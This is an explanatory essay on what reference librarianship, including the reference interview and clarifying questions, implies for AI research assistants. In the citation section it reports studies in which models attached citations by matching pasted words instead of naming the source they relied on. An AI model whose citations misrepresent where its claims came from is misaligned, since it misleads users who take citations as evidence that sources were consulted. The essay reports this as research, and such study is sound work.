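# What Reference Librarianship Implies for Trustworthy AI Research Assistants

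## Reference librarians and AI research assistants

A reference librarian helps people find, choose and use information. When someone asks for help at a desk or through a library's online chat, the librarian works out what the person wants, searches for it, often while the person watches, and gives them sources or refers them to someone better placed to help. An AI research assistant is a program that takes a question in ordinary language and writes an answer, usually with citations. The two jobs overlap a good deal. Librarians have done theirs for much longer and have written down how they think it should be done, so we can compare AI research assistants with library practice point by point.

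### What a reference librarian does

In the United States, the relevant documents come from the Reference and User Services Association (RUSA), a division of the American Library Association. RUSA's *Definition of Reference* (2021) defines reference as "providing assistance by using expertise in response to an information need." The accompanying notes limit this to current needs, which excludes formal classes and workshops planned in advance, though a reference exchange may also involve teaching. Usually the person with the need starts the exchange, but a library worker who notices someone struggling can start it too. Librarians call such an exchange a reference transaction, and they call the part in which they find out what the person needs the reference interview. The 2021 text replaced one from 2008. Its revisers wanted to get beyond the single transaction, so their examples of reference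 work include writing research guides and managing the library's resources.

The definition uses the word "assistance" rather than "answers". Librarians do answer plain factual questions, but the examples RUSA lists emphasize helping people find information: showing them how to search, identifying authoritative information, connecting them with it, and referring them to other resources. RUSA's *Professional Competencies for Reference and User Services Librarians*, which the association's board approved in September 2025, has much the same emphasis, defining these librarians as people who "assist, advise, and instruct users in accessing all forms of recorded knowledge".

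How a librarian should behave during the exchange is the subject of RUSA's *Guidelines for Behavioral Performance of Reference and Information Service Providers* (2023), which has six areas, running roughly in the order of a conversation:

- Inclusion. The library worker makes sure that everyone can reach and use the service, offers remote help as well as a desk, and deals with people without assumptions about them.
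- Approachability. This covers the moments before anyone has asked anything: being recognisable as staff, putting other work aside, avoiding jargon.
- Engagement. Here the reference interview gets going. The library worker listens, asks open and closed questions, restates the request and asks whether the restatement is right, and keeps any opinion of the topic private.
- Searching. The library worker asks what the person has already tried, shares the screen, explains the choice of sources and search terms, and changes course if the results miss.
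- Evaluation. The two of them judge whether what they found is accurate, current, biased, relevant, and in a language and at a reading level the person can use.
- Closure. Before ending, the library worker confirms that the person has what they came for, invites further questions, and refers them onward where that would help.

Suppose someone asks where the books on sleep are. A librarian following the guidelines would point to the shelf and also ask what prompted the question. The librarian might learn that the person flies to Tokyo on Friday and wants to know whether melatonin helps with jet lag. Answering that takes a different search in different sources, and the books on sleep might not have helped at all. The guidelines describe what the profession wants to happen, but they aren't evidence of how often it happens at real desks.

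Three of these habits are most relevant to AI assistants. One is clarifying the need before searching. RUSA explains in its introduction to engagement that people may ask for what they think a library worker can answer, what they are comfortable telling a stranger, or what they can put into words at that moment. The information scientist Robert Taylor called the result a "compromised need", a question that the asker has already reshaped to fit what the system seems able to deliver.

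Another is pointing to sources. The librarian in the example has to know where melatonin researchers publish, how to tell a good review article from a supplement seller's page, and how to show the traveller the difference. She doesn't have to know whether melatonin works, because the authority for the eventual claim comes from the source.

The guidelines provide the least support for the remaining habit, signalling uncertainty. Most of the relevant items concern scope. A library worker should explain when a question is beyond what the organisation can handle and help identify the right institution, and the 2025 competencies list tax assistance and medical subject matter as cases for referral. But a question can be within a library's scope and still have no settled answer. For such questions, the guidelines offer mainly general advice to help people weigh accuracy and reliability. An AI developer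 will therefore find less guidance here on how a system should express doubt than on how it should ask the user questions.

Much of reference work has nothing to do with research. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026) audited language models for fairness in library service, and its public-library test questions dealt with printing, signing and scanning documents, uploading a résumé, and getting back into a locked email account. Citations hardly matter for these tasks, but they are very important to someone who wants to know what the evidence says.

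### Three kinds of AI tool

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, well. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. After training, the model keeps the numbers but not the writing. The numbers encode much of what the writing contained, but they do not reliably record which document any of it came from.

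A memory-only model is a language model run without any means of searching. When asked for a study of melatonin and jet lag, it produces the author, title and year the same way it produces every other word. The reference may be real, particularly if the work is famous and appears often in the training text, or it may be a plausible blend of several real ones. A current example is Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from 2026, when run with no search tool connected. Almost any model becomes memory-only when its search is off, so the term describes a way of running a model as much as a type of product. This setup can be useful to libraries, because the three open models that *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* covers can run on a library's own machines without calls to an outside service, which gives the library more control over its patrons' data.

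A retrieval-grounded assistant fetches documents first and then writes from them. Google Scholar, the academic search engine, now works partly in this way. Its Scholar Labs search, introduced in November 2025, returns papers with an explanation of how each one answers the question. According to Google material reproduced by infoDOCKET (2025), the explanation draws on the full text where available. Google Scholar's *Quick Read* (2026), announced in August, covers a single paper in more depth. The reader clicks a link beside a search result and gets an overview and three sections: what the paper reports about the question, the methods behind those results, and some caveats. It appears only for papers the reader can access, and for now only for articles in English. Other tools write one answer from several papers. The Allen Institute for AI, which also runs the paper database Semantic Scholar,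 offers one tool for finding papers and another for writing a response from them, both under the name Asta.

A deep research agent does its own searching. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues describe how the agent sends a query, reads the results, uses them to choose the next query, and repeats this until it reaches an answer. In training, a single attempt at a question often takes hundreds of searches. Their agent, DR-Tulu2-4B, learned by trial and reward on general web questions, financial filings and scientific literature. It averages 49.3 across ten benchmarks for deep research agents, compared with 39.6 for the best earlier open agent. OpenAI's Deep Research is a well-known commercial counterpart.

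DR-Tulu2-4B started out as Qwen3.5-4B, so the same small model is at both ends of this range, once with only its training to rely on and once with a search engine and a lot of practice using it. Anyone asking whether "AI" gets its citations right therefore needs to specify which model and what it could look up.

### What one can ask of a citation

Citation existence refers to whether the cited work or web address is real. A reader can usually check this in a minute by looking it up, and Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, count invented references among the faults that are relatively easy to spot. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means writing from fetched documents.) Early versions of ChatGPT, which had no search, often invented references. Turner (2026), in *Agent Skill*, a researcher's blog post from December, writes that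 models don't fabricate references nearly as much as they used to.

Turner still built a tool for checking citations, because a real reference can be attached to the wrong claim. Citation faithfulness means that the cited source supports the claim it is attached to. A careful trial of melatonin in night-shift workers, for example, is the wrong source for a claim about jet lag. Turner also worries about human writers, himself included, because it is easy to claim more than the evidence supports. In his own example, he had cited a 2009 paper when he meant a 2007 paper by the same two authors. Companies have begun to sell tools that help with this. *Google Antigravity Adds Citation Checks and Data Extraction* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 Google added a Citation Checker to its Antigravity software to help research teams check claims against their sources.

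Source reliance is harder to see, because it concerns whether the model drew the claim from the cited source or wrote the claim first and attached the source afterwards. Wallat and colleagues illustrate it with a model that is asked for the capital of Germany and given two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and one praising the city's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin". If it cites the nightlife document, the citation doesn't support the claim, and anyone who opens the document can tell. If it cites the other document, the citation supports the claim, but the reader can't tell whether the model took "Berlin" from that document or produced it from training and then found a document that agreed, since the printed answer is the same either way.

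The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Wallat and colleagues use "citation correctness" for citation faithfulness in the sense just given, meaning that the document supports the statement. They reserve "citation faithfulness" for the stricter case where the document was among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Two papers can therefore report very different "faithfulness" figures for the same system and both be correct.

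Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show a case in which a model's printed citation did not match the source it relied on. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, five retrieved passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article on Ledger. They then pasted four words of the model's own answer onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger passage was still there and still supported the claim. On three sets of questions built on Wikipedia, the citations for 9% to 15% of the model's claims moved to the passage with the pasted words. On a fourth set, built on web pages, about 3% did.

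Wallat and colleagues had earlier run a similar test on Command R+, a much larger model from 2024, and found rates as high as 57%. Khan and Bhuyan point out that such a test should also count how often the model would have cited the passage with nothing pasted in. In one version of the earlier test, the passage was one the model had already cited for something else, and the raw rate for that version turns out to be almost uninformative. Wallat and colleagues also concede that the test assumes the model's inner workings stay the same when the extra text is added, which nobody had verified. Both experiments used models that are now old, but they establish that a model can attach a citation by matching words. A citation at the end of a sentence is therefore weak evidence of where the sentence came from.

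Whether the system consulted a source before reaching its conclusion can matter even when the source supports the claim. It doesn't matter very much to readers who open the source and read it, but it matters a lot to those who take the citation as a sign that the system consulted the evidence first. Many readers in law and medicine will take it that way, because the documents are long and difficult.

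### Why compare the two, and where the comparison may fail

Most people who ask a librarian for help either can't state exactly what they need or can't judge on sight whether a reply is right. The traveller asked for books on sleep, and if someone handed her a paper on melatonin, she might not be able to tell whether the trial was any good. People bring the same two problems to an AI assistant. Reference practice developed in response to these problems. Librarians ask questions to clarify what a person needs, then search and evaluate sources with them. Neither method requires the librarian to be an expert on the subject, so some of this practice might transfer to AI assistants. The RUSA competencies of 2025 already list chatbots and AI tools among the forms of service that a librarian should be able to evaluate.

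The comparison has an obvious weakness, because an AI assistant usually writes the synthesis, which a librarian seldom does. A librarian who finds four papers on melatonin hands them over. She may have chosen badly, but the traveller reads the papers themselves and draws her own conclusion. An assistant that turns the same four papers into two paragraphs has written sentences that appear in none of them, and each sentence can overstate a finding or credit it to the wrong paper. Citation faithfulness and source reliance are hardly problems at a reference desk, because the librarian makes few claims that need support. Good habits developed at the desk would therefore not have had to deal with them.

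The contrast is still one of degree. Librarians write research guides and lists of frequently asked questions, and some AI tools do not synthesise sources. In *Scholar Labs Early Review*, Tay recalls that Anurag Acharya, a founder of Google Scholar, doubted in 2024 that language models could summarise several papers accurately. According to Google Scholar, Quick Read presents one paper at a time and leaves readers to combine several themselves, roughly as a librarian would.

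## How librarians find out what a person needs

The traveller in the earlier example had one question in mind and asked another. Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968) examines why people do this and how a librarian can recover their original question. According to Tyckoson (2015), in a commentary of the same title, Taylor's article is the most cited journal article in library science, and both standard textbooks on reference work have cited it in every edition.

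### Taylor's four levels of need

Taylor describes four levels of need, which shade into one another. For the traveller they might look like this:

- Visceral need. This is the actual need before the person has put it into words, and it may be only a vague dissatisfaction. The traveller remembers how wretched she felt after her last long flight.
- Conscious need. The person now has a description in mind, but a rambling one. She could tell a friend that she flies on Friday, that she never sleeps on planes, and that someone at work takes something for it.
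- Formalized need. The person can say in concrete terms what she is unsure of, whether or not a library could answer it in that form. Does melatonin help with jet lag?
- Compromised need. This is the question as reshaped for the library. Where are the books on sleep?

The librarian usually hears the compromised need first. Taylor sees her job as working back with the person to the formalized need, or even to the conscious one, and then turning that into a search. The search still has to fit the catalogue, so the need gets compromised again, but this time by someone who knows how the catalogue works.

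Taylor gives several reasons why people ask for less than they want, or for something else. One librarian told him that school and public libraries had taught people to expect little help, so they apologised for interrupting when they came to the desk. People are also embarrassed that they often can't define what they want, and a very specific question hides this better than a vague one. Their questions also depend on whom they think they are talking to. "For most people, I am the information system," another librarian said. An engineer will ramble to a colleague but gives a stranger at a desk a tidy request, often for a particular book or report.

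His examples come from the librarians he interviewed. One person asked for an address from a directory, and the request led to a search on molds. Another asked for a copy of *Aviation Week* and turned out to need research for a company proposal on commercial aviation. A third wanted to check that a certain place existed, but he needed information on rat repellents. In each case, the librarian could have supplied what the person asked for and been of little use.

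### The five filters

Taylor's librarians tried to learn five kinds of information, which he calls filters. They come up in roughly the order below, though one remark can supply several.

Librarians first establish the subject of the request, which can take some work. One man asked for material on "contact terminals". The librarian suggested the spring terminals used in jacks, then soldered terminals, and after a few exchanges established that the man meant wrapped terminals. The librarian credited his experience in radio engineering, which let him picture the parts.

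Taylor considers motivation probably the most critical filter. People who can't describe the information they want can usually explain why they want it, and their purpose may completely change the subject of the search.

Personal background covers the person's position, experience with the library, and existing knowledge of the topic. *The Reference Interview* (Brown, 2008) gives the example of a request for "information on breast cancer", which could come from a graduate student in biology, a high school student writing a paper, or a woman who has just received a diagnosis. Each would need quite different things. Sometimes the person at the desk is asking for someone else. One of Taylor's librarians described competent researchers who came as messengers for a vice president and didn't know what he wanted the information for.

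The librarian also has to fit the inquiry to the way the library organises its files. Inquirers usually don't know the filing rules as the librarian does, but they may still have a useful clue. One inquirer vaguely remembered seeing something in the proceedings of an engineering society from about 1963, and that was enough to give the librarian a place to start.

The last filter is the kind of answer the person will accept. Someone who needs an answer in thirty minutes has already ruled out most kinds. Someone asking about a neighboring field often wants a single review article rather than a full search.

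Taylor also thought a machine could help people define a subject, choose a type of answer and translate their words into the catalogue's terms. Motive and background seemed too hard in 1968. Even so, he suggested that a program like ELIZA, an early conversation program, could ask people what they intended to do with the information. The program couldn't do much with the reply, but answering might force people to think about what they were asking.

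Taylor's evidence for this is thin, and he says so. He taped open-ended interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with special librarians and information specialists, and wrote that quantitative data on the process were "non-existent". He left out public and academic librarians because special librarians deal with more substantive questions from more demanding people. He also had about twenty undergraduates keep records of their searches. One of them wanted to know how a particular amplifier worked, ran out of sources on it, and settled for how such amplifiers work in general. This illustrates Taylor's claim that questions change during a search.

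Pikas (2007), in *Communication is the Key Skill for Reference Librarians*, points out that Taylor's article does not describe how he chose his librarians or analysed what they told him. She adds that the four levels, the most cited part, did not come from the interviews. They appear in an earlier paper by Taylor, where he credits them partly to another author. The filters therefore have some basis in what working librarians reported, but the levels are better read as a helpful description of the problem than as a finding about how people think.

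### The steps of the interview

Librarians generally begin with open questions, which leave the reply up to the person. *Are We Getting Warmer?* (Radford and Connaway, 2007), a study of how librarians clarify requests in online chat, gives the example "How are you hoping to use this information?" and quotes an older description of open questions as "invitations to talk". *Reference Interview*, Le Moyne College Library's guide for desk staff, notes that you can ask an open question without knowing anything about the subject. The reply may also show that the person should see a librarian with more expertise.

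Librarians ask closed questions later. These call for a yes or no, or a choice among a few options, such as books or articles. They are quick, but each one relies on a guess about what the person might mean. The librarian who asked about terminals could guess sensibly because he knew the field. A librarian who didn't know it might have offered the man one wrong guess after another, or led him to accept something merely close to what he needed.

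The librarian then restates the request in a sentence or two. This gives the person something definite to correct, which is easier than describing a need well from scratch.

Librarians can also find out what a person needs by showing them documents from a trial search. Taylor describes librarians who paused their questions, searched briefly, and came back to ask, "Is this what you mean?" The person's reaction narrows the subject further, and the two may repeat the process several times.

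The interview ends with a closing check. The Ohio Library Council's *Module 3*, part of a training course for library staff, words it as "does this completely answer your question?" The word "completely" is useful because a polite person will say yes to "Is that all right?" even when half the question is unanswered.

### Neutral questioning

Asking someone an open question about their topic may not help if they can't describe it. In *Neutral questioning*, Dervin and Dewdney (1986) proposed a technique that gives the person something easier to talk about. It grew out of Dervin's theory of sense-making, in which a person runs into a gap in their understanding and wants help getting past it. The librarian asks about the situation that led to the request, the gap the person faces, and how they expect to use the help. People can answer in their own words, as they can with open questions, but the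 librarian still directs the conversation by choosing what to ask about.

Librarians are often advised not to ask "Why do you want this?" Dewdney and Michell, in *Asking Why Questions in the Reference Interview*, explain that the question is ambiguous and can draw an unproductive or even hostile reply. A person may hear it as a demand to justify the request. They suggest either explaining the reason for the question or asking a neutral one instead. A neutral question such as "What would you like to do with it?" assumes that the person has a good reason and lets them say as little about it as they like.

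The following invented exchange uses all of these moves. A man at a public library desk asks, "Have you got anything on turmeric?"

"What would you like to know about it?" the librarian asks (open question). He supposes he wants to know whether it's any good. "What got you looking into it?" (neutral question about the situation). He says his mother has bad knees, and her neighbour swears by turmeric capsules. "And where are you stuck?" (neutral question about the gap). He can't tell whether to believe the neighbour's claim that the capsules work as well as painkillers. "What would you like to do with whatever we find?" (neutral question about the use). His mother is seeing her doctor on Thursday, and he wants to give her something short to take along.

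The librarian asks, "Do you know if it's arthritis?" (closed question). He says it's osteoarthritis in both knees. "So you want to know whether turmeric capsules ease the pain of knee osteoarthritis as well as ordinary painkillers do, in something short your mother can show her doctor. Is that right?" (restatement). He says yes, but he also wants to know whether the capsules are safe, because she takes warfarin. The librarian turns the screen towards him and searches for reviews. "Is this the sort of thing?" (trial search). The top result is about a cream, so the librarian limits the search to turmeric taken by mouth, and he picks out a review with a plain summary. "Does that completely answer your question?" (closing check). He says it doesn't cover warfarin. The librarian searches for that separately and suggests that his mother also ask a pharmacist.

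The request for "anything on turmeric" is now a question a librarian can search: in people with knee osteoarthritis, does turmeric taken by mouth relieve pain as well as standard painkillers, and does it interact with warfarin? Warfarin came up only because the librarian restated the request, and it might easily have been left out again without the closing check.

A librarian who only typed "turmeric" into the catalogue might well have sent him to the cookery shelves. The foreword to *Voices from the Other Side* (2007), a study of library users across New Zealand, describes staff who work in much this way, typing a few words of the request into the catalogue and silently handing over a list of shelf numbers. According to the foreword, the user then has a poor chance of getting a helpful answer.

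### Which behaviours help

Many librarians don't find out what the person needs. Naismith, in *Reference Communication* (1996), reports a study by Joan Durrance in which observers judged that only 27% of 266 librarians had done so.

The strongest evidence that the interview affects the answer comes from Maryland. In 1983 the state's library agency had people put the same 40 questions to each of 60 public library branches, half in person and half by telephone, without telling staff that it was a test. Ralph Gers and Lillie Seward published the results in 1985, and Dyson (1999) described the whole project for the agency in *Improving Quality of Documents Reference Service*. Correct answers were associated with how the librarian communicated, but not with the size of the collection, the number of staff, how busy they were or how long they spent on a question. Naismith reports that librarians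 in the study who asked whether they had answered the question were right 76% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't ask.

Some of that gap may arise because librarians find it easier to ask "Does that answer your question?" when they are fairly sure it does. The agency got better evidence when it put more than two hundred staff through a three-day workshop on the behaviours and then tested the same branches again. The trained librarians answered over 77% of the questions correctly, against 60% for the untrained. Dyson attributes the difference to the training, but she mentions no random assignment, and the librarians who went may have been keener or better supported than those who didn't. The workshop also taught the behaviours together and had colleagues coach one another afterwards, so the result doesn't show the effect of any single question.

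The 1983 survey's definition of "correct" is also disputed. Dudak found in *The Myth of Half Right Reference* that the survey counted an answer as correct only if the librarian stated it, with or without a source. In 10% of cases the librarian gave the person a source that contained the answer, and the survey counted these as failures. Dudak would accept those cases, along with referrals and with directions that led to the answer, which raises the success rate from 55% to 81%. Her objection is reasonable because so much of reference work is helping people find things, but her recount covers only the overall rate, so it doesn't show whether the gap between librarians who checked and librarians who didn't would also shrink.

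Studies of online chat reference have mostly measured user satisfaction. Kwon and Gregory (2007), in *The Effects of Librarians' Behavioral Performance on User Satisfaction in Chat Reference*, matched 422 transcripts from a Florida public library system with the surveys that users filled in afterwards. They coded each transcript for ten behaviours from RUSA's 2004 guidelines and scored satisfaction from 3 to 15. Asking at the end whether the question had been answered was the strongest predictor of satisfaction. Users averaged 13.58 when the librarian asked and 11.90 when the librarian did not. Searching with or for the user, offering sources, listening courteously and inviting the user to come back also predicted higher satisfaction.

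Inquiring, which here covered rephrasing, clarifying and asking questions, had no clear effect. The averages were 13.04 with it and 12.51 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Kwon and Gregory suggest that asking questions doesn't guarantee an answer, and that people who use chat may only want a quick one.

In *Dissatisfaction in Chat Reference Users*, Logan and colleagues studied 473 chats at Ontario universities in 2016. Chats in which the librarian asked a clarifying question had roughly twice the odds of a dissatisfied or neutral rating, after allowing for the other behaviours in their model. The closing check made no significant difference in that model, although it did matter whether both sides agreed that the chat was over. By contrast, in an earlier Canadian study, Kirsti Nilsen sent library students to ask real questions and found that they tended to be dissatisfied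 when staff skipped the reference interview. Logan and colleagues suspect that the students knew what a reference interview should look like and rated the staff on that basis.

None of this shows that clarifying questions make the service worse. Librarians ask more of them when a request is difficult or muddled, and such requests are the most likely to end badly whatever the librarian does. Neither chat study controlled for difficulty. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether the answer was right. Naismith notes that satisfaction was often above 90% in surveys from a period when accuracy was about 55% in tests. Logan and colleagues still call clarifying questions necessary. Judging by their comments, users were annoyed when a librarian didn't understand what they wanted, and fewer questions probably wouldn't have fixed that.

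### What the interview costs

The interview takes time, especially in text. vanDuinkerken, Stephens and MacDonald (2009), in *The Chat Reference Interview*, cite an estimate that a typed conversation takes 600% longer than a spoken one. They read 1,435 chats from one semester at Texas A&M University, where most users said they were in a hurry. The librarians asked an open question in 565 of the chats, restated the request in 197, and checked at the end of 494 that they had answered it. Not every chat needed these steps, but the librarians clearly left out much of the interview. Even so, 82% of the transcripts contained some sign that the user was satisfied.

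These questions also reduce privacy. By the end of the turmeric conversation, the librarian, a stranger at a public desk, knew the diagnosis and medication of a woman who wasn't there. The librarian needed both facts to search properly. Neutral questions let people decide how much to disclose, but they work by encouraging people to talk about their lives, and someone who has come about a divorce or a debt may prefer a worse answer to disclosing more. Chat also creates a written record. The Ontario service routinely archived its transcripts and told users in its privacy policy that researchers might study them.

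One of Taylor's librarians had already complained about written requests. People assume that a written question is clear, he said, "But you get no feedback with writing." In chat, librarians do get feedback, but slowly, and without the tone of voice or puzzled look that prompts a librarian at a desk to ask again. vanDuinkerken and her colleagues concluded that chat needs its own behavioural standards. They recommend teaching staff to recognise when a question needs an interview, since someone who types "How do I access Academic Search Premier?" just wants a link.

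## When an AI assistant should ask before answering

A librarian has a second or two to decide whether to interview the person making a request or just give them a link. An AI assistant has to make the same choice with every typed request, but it can't see whether the person looks puzzled.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose someone types "Is melatonin safe?" and there is a 70% chance that she is asking for herself and a 30% chance that she is asking for her child, which calls for a different answer. If the right answer scores 1 and an answer to the wrong reading scores 0, an assistant that guesses the most likely reading scores p on average, where p is the probability of that reading, here 0.7. An assistant that asks learns which reading is right and scores 1 − c, where c is the penalty for taking up her time and irritating her. If c is 0.1, asking scores 0.9, so the assistant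 should ask. In general, it should ask when the chance of guessing wrong is larger than the penalty for asking (1 − p > c). If p were 0.95, guessing would score higher than asking, so the assistant should answer without asking.

An assistant could usually ask any of several questions, and *Value of Information* (2026) extends the rule to choose among them. For each question, the assistant estimates how well it could do after each possible reply and averages the estimates. It then subtracts how well it could do by answering now, and a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest net value, or answers if no question's value is above zero. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that a question can't have positive value if the reply would change nothing. For example, asking the man with the turmeric question how old his mother's neighbour is wouldn't change the search.

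Scoring every wrong reading as 0 treats all mistakes as equally bad. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) argues that uncertainty matters most when mistakes have serious consequences. If a parent might give a small child an adult dose, the wrong reading could score −2 instead, and guessing would then average only 0.1.

The rule also assumes that the user can answer the question, but she may not be able to when her need is still half-formed. *CAPTURE* (2026) considers a case with two readings and a chance e that the user's reply points to the wrong one. Asking is then better than guessing only when 1 − p > c + e. If p is 0.7 and c is 0.1, guessing scores 0.7. Asking scores 0.8 when e is 0.1, but only 0.65 when e is 0.25, so in the second case the assistant should guess. The value of e is probably high when an assistant asks lay people technical questions.

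A wrong guess may also be partly useful. If it still gives the user 0.8 of the value she wanted, guessing has an average value of 0.94, which is better than asking.

The assistant can also state an assumption and proceed: "I've taken this to be about an adult. Tell me if it's for a child." She has her answer at once if the assumption is right, and otherwise she corrects it and waits for another answer. If needing a second attempt lowers the answer's value to her by 0.2, this option averages 0.94, which again beats asking. For a long report that takes half an hour to produce and ten minutes to read, the reduction might be 0.5, and the average drops to 0.85. This option also depends on her noticing the assumption and knowing when it is wrong.

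### How often assistants ask

Assistants ask far less often than such calculations would suggest. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 requests to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. To test models on such requests, they took 250 complete requests and made two vaguer versions of each. In their example, a user wants an article summarised in five bullet points with a focus on the economic implications. The first version hides the goal by changing "summarize" to "work on". The second also drops details, leaving "Help me work on this article."

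The test covered seven models, including three leading commercial ones from early 2026. GPT-5.4 asked a question on 1.6% of the requests with a hidden goal and on 10.8% of the vaguest ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked on 8.8% and 8.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 2.4% and 3.6%. The test counts asking as correct for every vague request, although a good guess would sometimes serve the user better. Even so, guessing seems unlikely to be best nine times out of ten when the request is to "work on" an article.

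Librarians often skip the clarifying question too, as they did in the Texas A&M chats. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working on a joint task rarely asked about ambiguous wording. They acted on a presumption and corrected any misunderstanding later. Collaborators can usually do that easily, but a user may never discover that the assistant answered a different question.

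*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested whether ten older models, the newest being GPT-4.1, recognised ambiguous questions and asked for clarification. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. Many also called clear questions ambiguous, so the title overstates what they knew. When told to answer the same questions, the models asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. They asked even less often when the prompt included retrieved passages, although search results can show that a question has several possible answers. This matters for research assistants that search before answering. A passage that answers one reading of the question seems to make that reading look like the only one.

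### What happens to deep research

A deep research agent has more reason to ask, because misreading the question wastes a long search and leaves the user with a long report that answers the wrong question. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested what such agents do with incomplete questions. They first had three junior researchers use an agent in their own work for two weeks and rewrite any question that got an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version added information missing from the first. This was most often the scope, such as a period or population, followed by the proper technical terms and then preferences about the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks and marked the agents' reports against the original, complete questions.

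On one benchmark, ResearchQA, the agent DR Tulu-8B, a predecessor of DR-Tulu2-4B, dropped from 0.79 on complete questions to 0.62 when the scope was missing and 0.29 when all removable details were missing. Over the same range, GPT-5.4 with search tools dropped from 0.61 to 0.22. One complete question asked about a nebulised drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question didn't mention the surgery, DR Tulu-8B wrote mostly about people coughing up blood from their lungs, and its score halved.

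Checking the citations would not have revealed this, because a report can do well on citation faithfulness while answering a question the user didn't ask. Among the documents that DR Tulu-8B cited, 50.5% supported their claims when the question was complete and 50.9% when its details were removed. For GPT-5.4, the share fell from 70.9% to 68.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The agents rarely asked for the missing information. On the questions with the least detail, GPT-5.4 asked in 13% to 18% of runs, depending on the benchmark, and the two agents trained specifically for deep research asked in 2% or fewer. More often the agents stated an assumption, and most often they showed no sign of noticing a gap. In three of the four kinds of incomplete question, scores fell further when agents stated an assumption than when they showed no sign of noticing a gap. The assumptions may not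 have caused the larger drop, since agents probably state them when a question is especially unclear. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that an agent can simply state its guess and be right. The agents also received no replies to their questions, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop in scores asking would have prevented.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed one piece of the instructions from multi-step computer tasks and supplied it to agents at different points. On a set of tool-use tasks, agents without the goal succeeded at least once in three tries 40% of the time, compared with 80% for agents with full instructions. Learning the goal a tenth of the way through raised the rate to 78%. Learning it three tenths of the way through raised it only to 50%, and by seven tenths the information made no difference. A missing data source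 was less urgent, and supplying it still helped about halfway through. The samples were small and the tasks weren't literature searches, but a research agent that has run a hundred searches on the wrong population is in much the same position as an agent that learns its goal late.

In a separate part of the study, agents had a tool for asking a simulated user questions. GPT-5.2 used it in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude are much higher than the other studies would suggest, perhaps because the tool made asking an obvious option. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a session and Claude 50%, which is too late for a question about the goal.

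### Why they answer at once

When developers train a model to follow instructions, people or another model usually score its replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If they score each reply on its own, a clarifying question looks less helpful than a plausible guess because it doesn't contain an answer, and the score misses the benefit the question brings in the next turn.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. A simulated user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code, but the code also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't want. Another reply asks about such choices first. A judge scoring the helpfulness of each reply preferred the code. Scoring for correctness gave neither an advantage, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code.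 The question scored well ahead only when the scoring included the next two or three turns.

Telling a model to ask clarifying questions can change its behaviour without retraining, which suggests that it can already ask them. When Zhang and colleagues gave this instruction to Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from 2026, it asked questions on 38% of the requests with a hidden goal, up from 1.6%. But it also asked questions on 43% of the requests that were already complete.

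### Training a model to ask

Wu and colleagues' remedy was to score the conversation that a reply leads to. Their method works as follows:

1. The model being trained reads a conversation so far and writes a possible reply, which may be a question or an answer.
2. A second model plays the user. It has a goal that the first model can't see, and the two continue the conversation for a few turns.
3. The program scores the whole conversation. It gives credit for a final result that meets the goal, such as code that passes its tests, takes some away for length, and adds a judge model's rating of how well the exchange went.
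4. It repeats the simulation and averages the scores, and this average becomes the reward for the original reply.
5. Training makes replies with higher rewards more likely.

A question can now receive a high reward, but only if it proves useful. The length penalty acts like c in the asking rule, because an unhelpful question only makes the conversation longer.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, in this way and had 201 people each write a document with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people finished 10.4% sooner. People took longest with the third assistant, the original model instructed to ask questions, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over." On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for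 the original, but also on about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

Zhang and colleagues designed DialogGRPO to teach a model both whether to ask a question and which one to ask. They start with requests whose missing details they know. At each point in a conversation, a strong model proposes several questions, a simulated user replies, and the program records which details each question recovers. The program scores each question on those details and on the quality of the final answers it can lead to. It then compares the questions proposed at the same point, and training favours the better ones. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-27B asked questions before and after training.

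| Qwen3.5-27B | Goal hidden | Goal and details hidden | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With an instruction to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| After DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

On the vaguest requests, a score for how well the final answer covered what the user wanted also rose, from 0.38 to 0.67. These figures come from the same kind of data the model trained on, with a simulated user who always replied helpfully to a relevant question. Zhang and colleagues accept that the gains would probably be smaller with real users. On AmbigQA, a separate set of factual questions, the trained model asked for clarification on only 16% of the ambiguous ones, up from 1% before training but still far below 90%.

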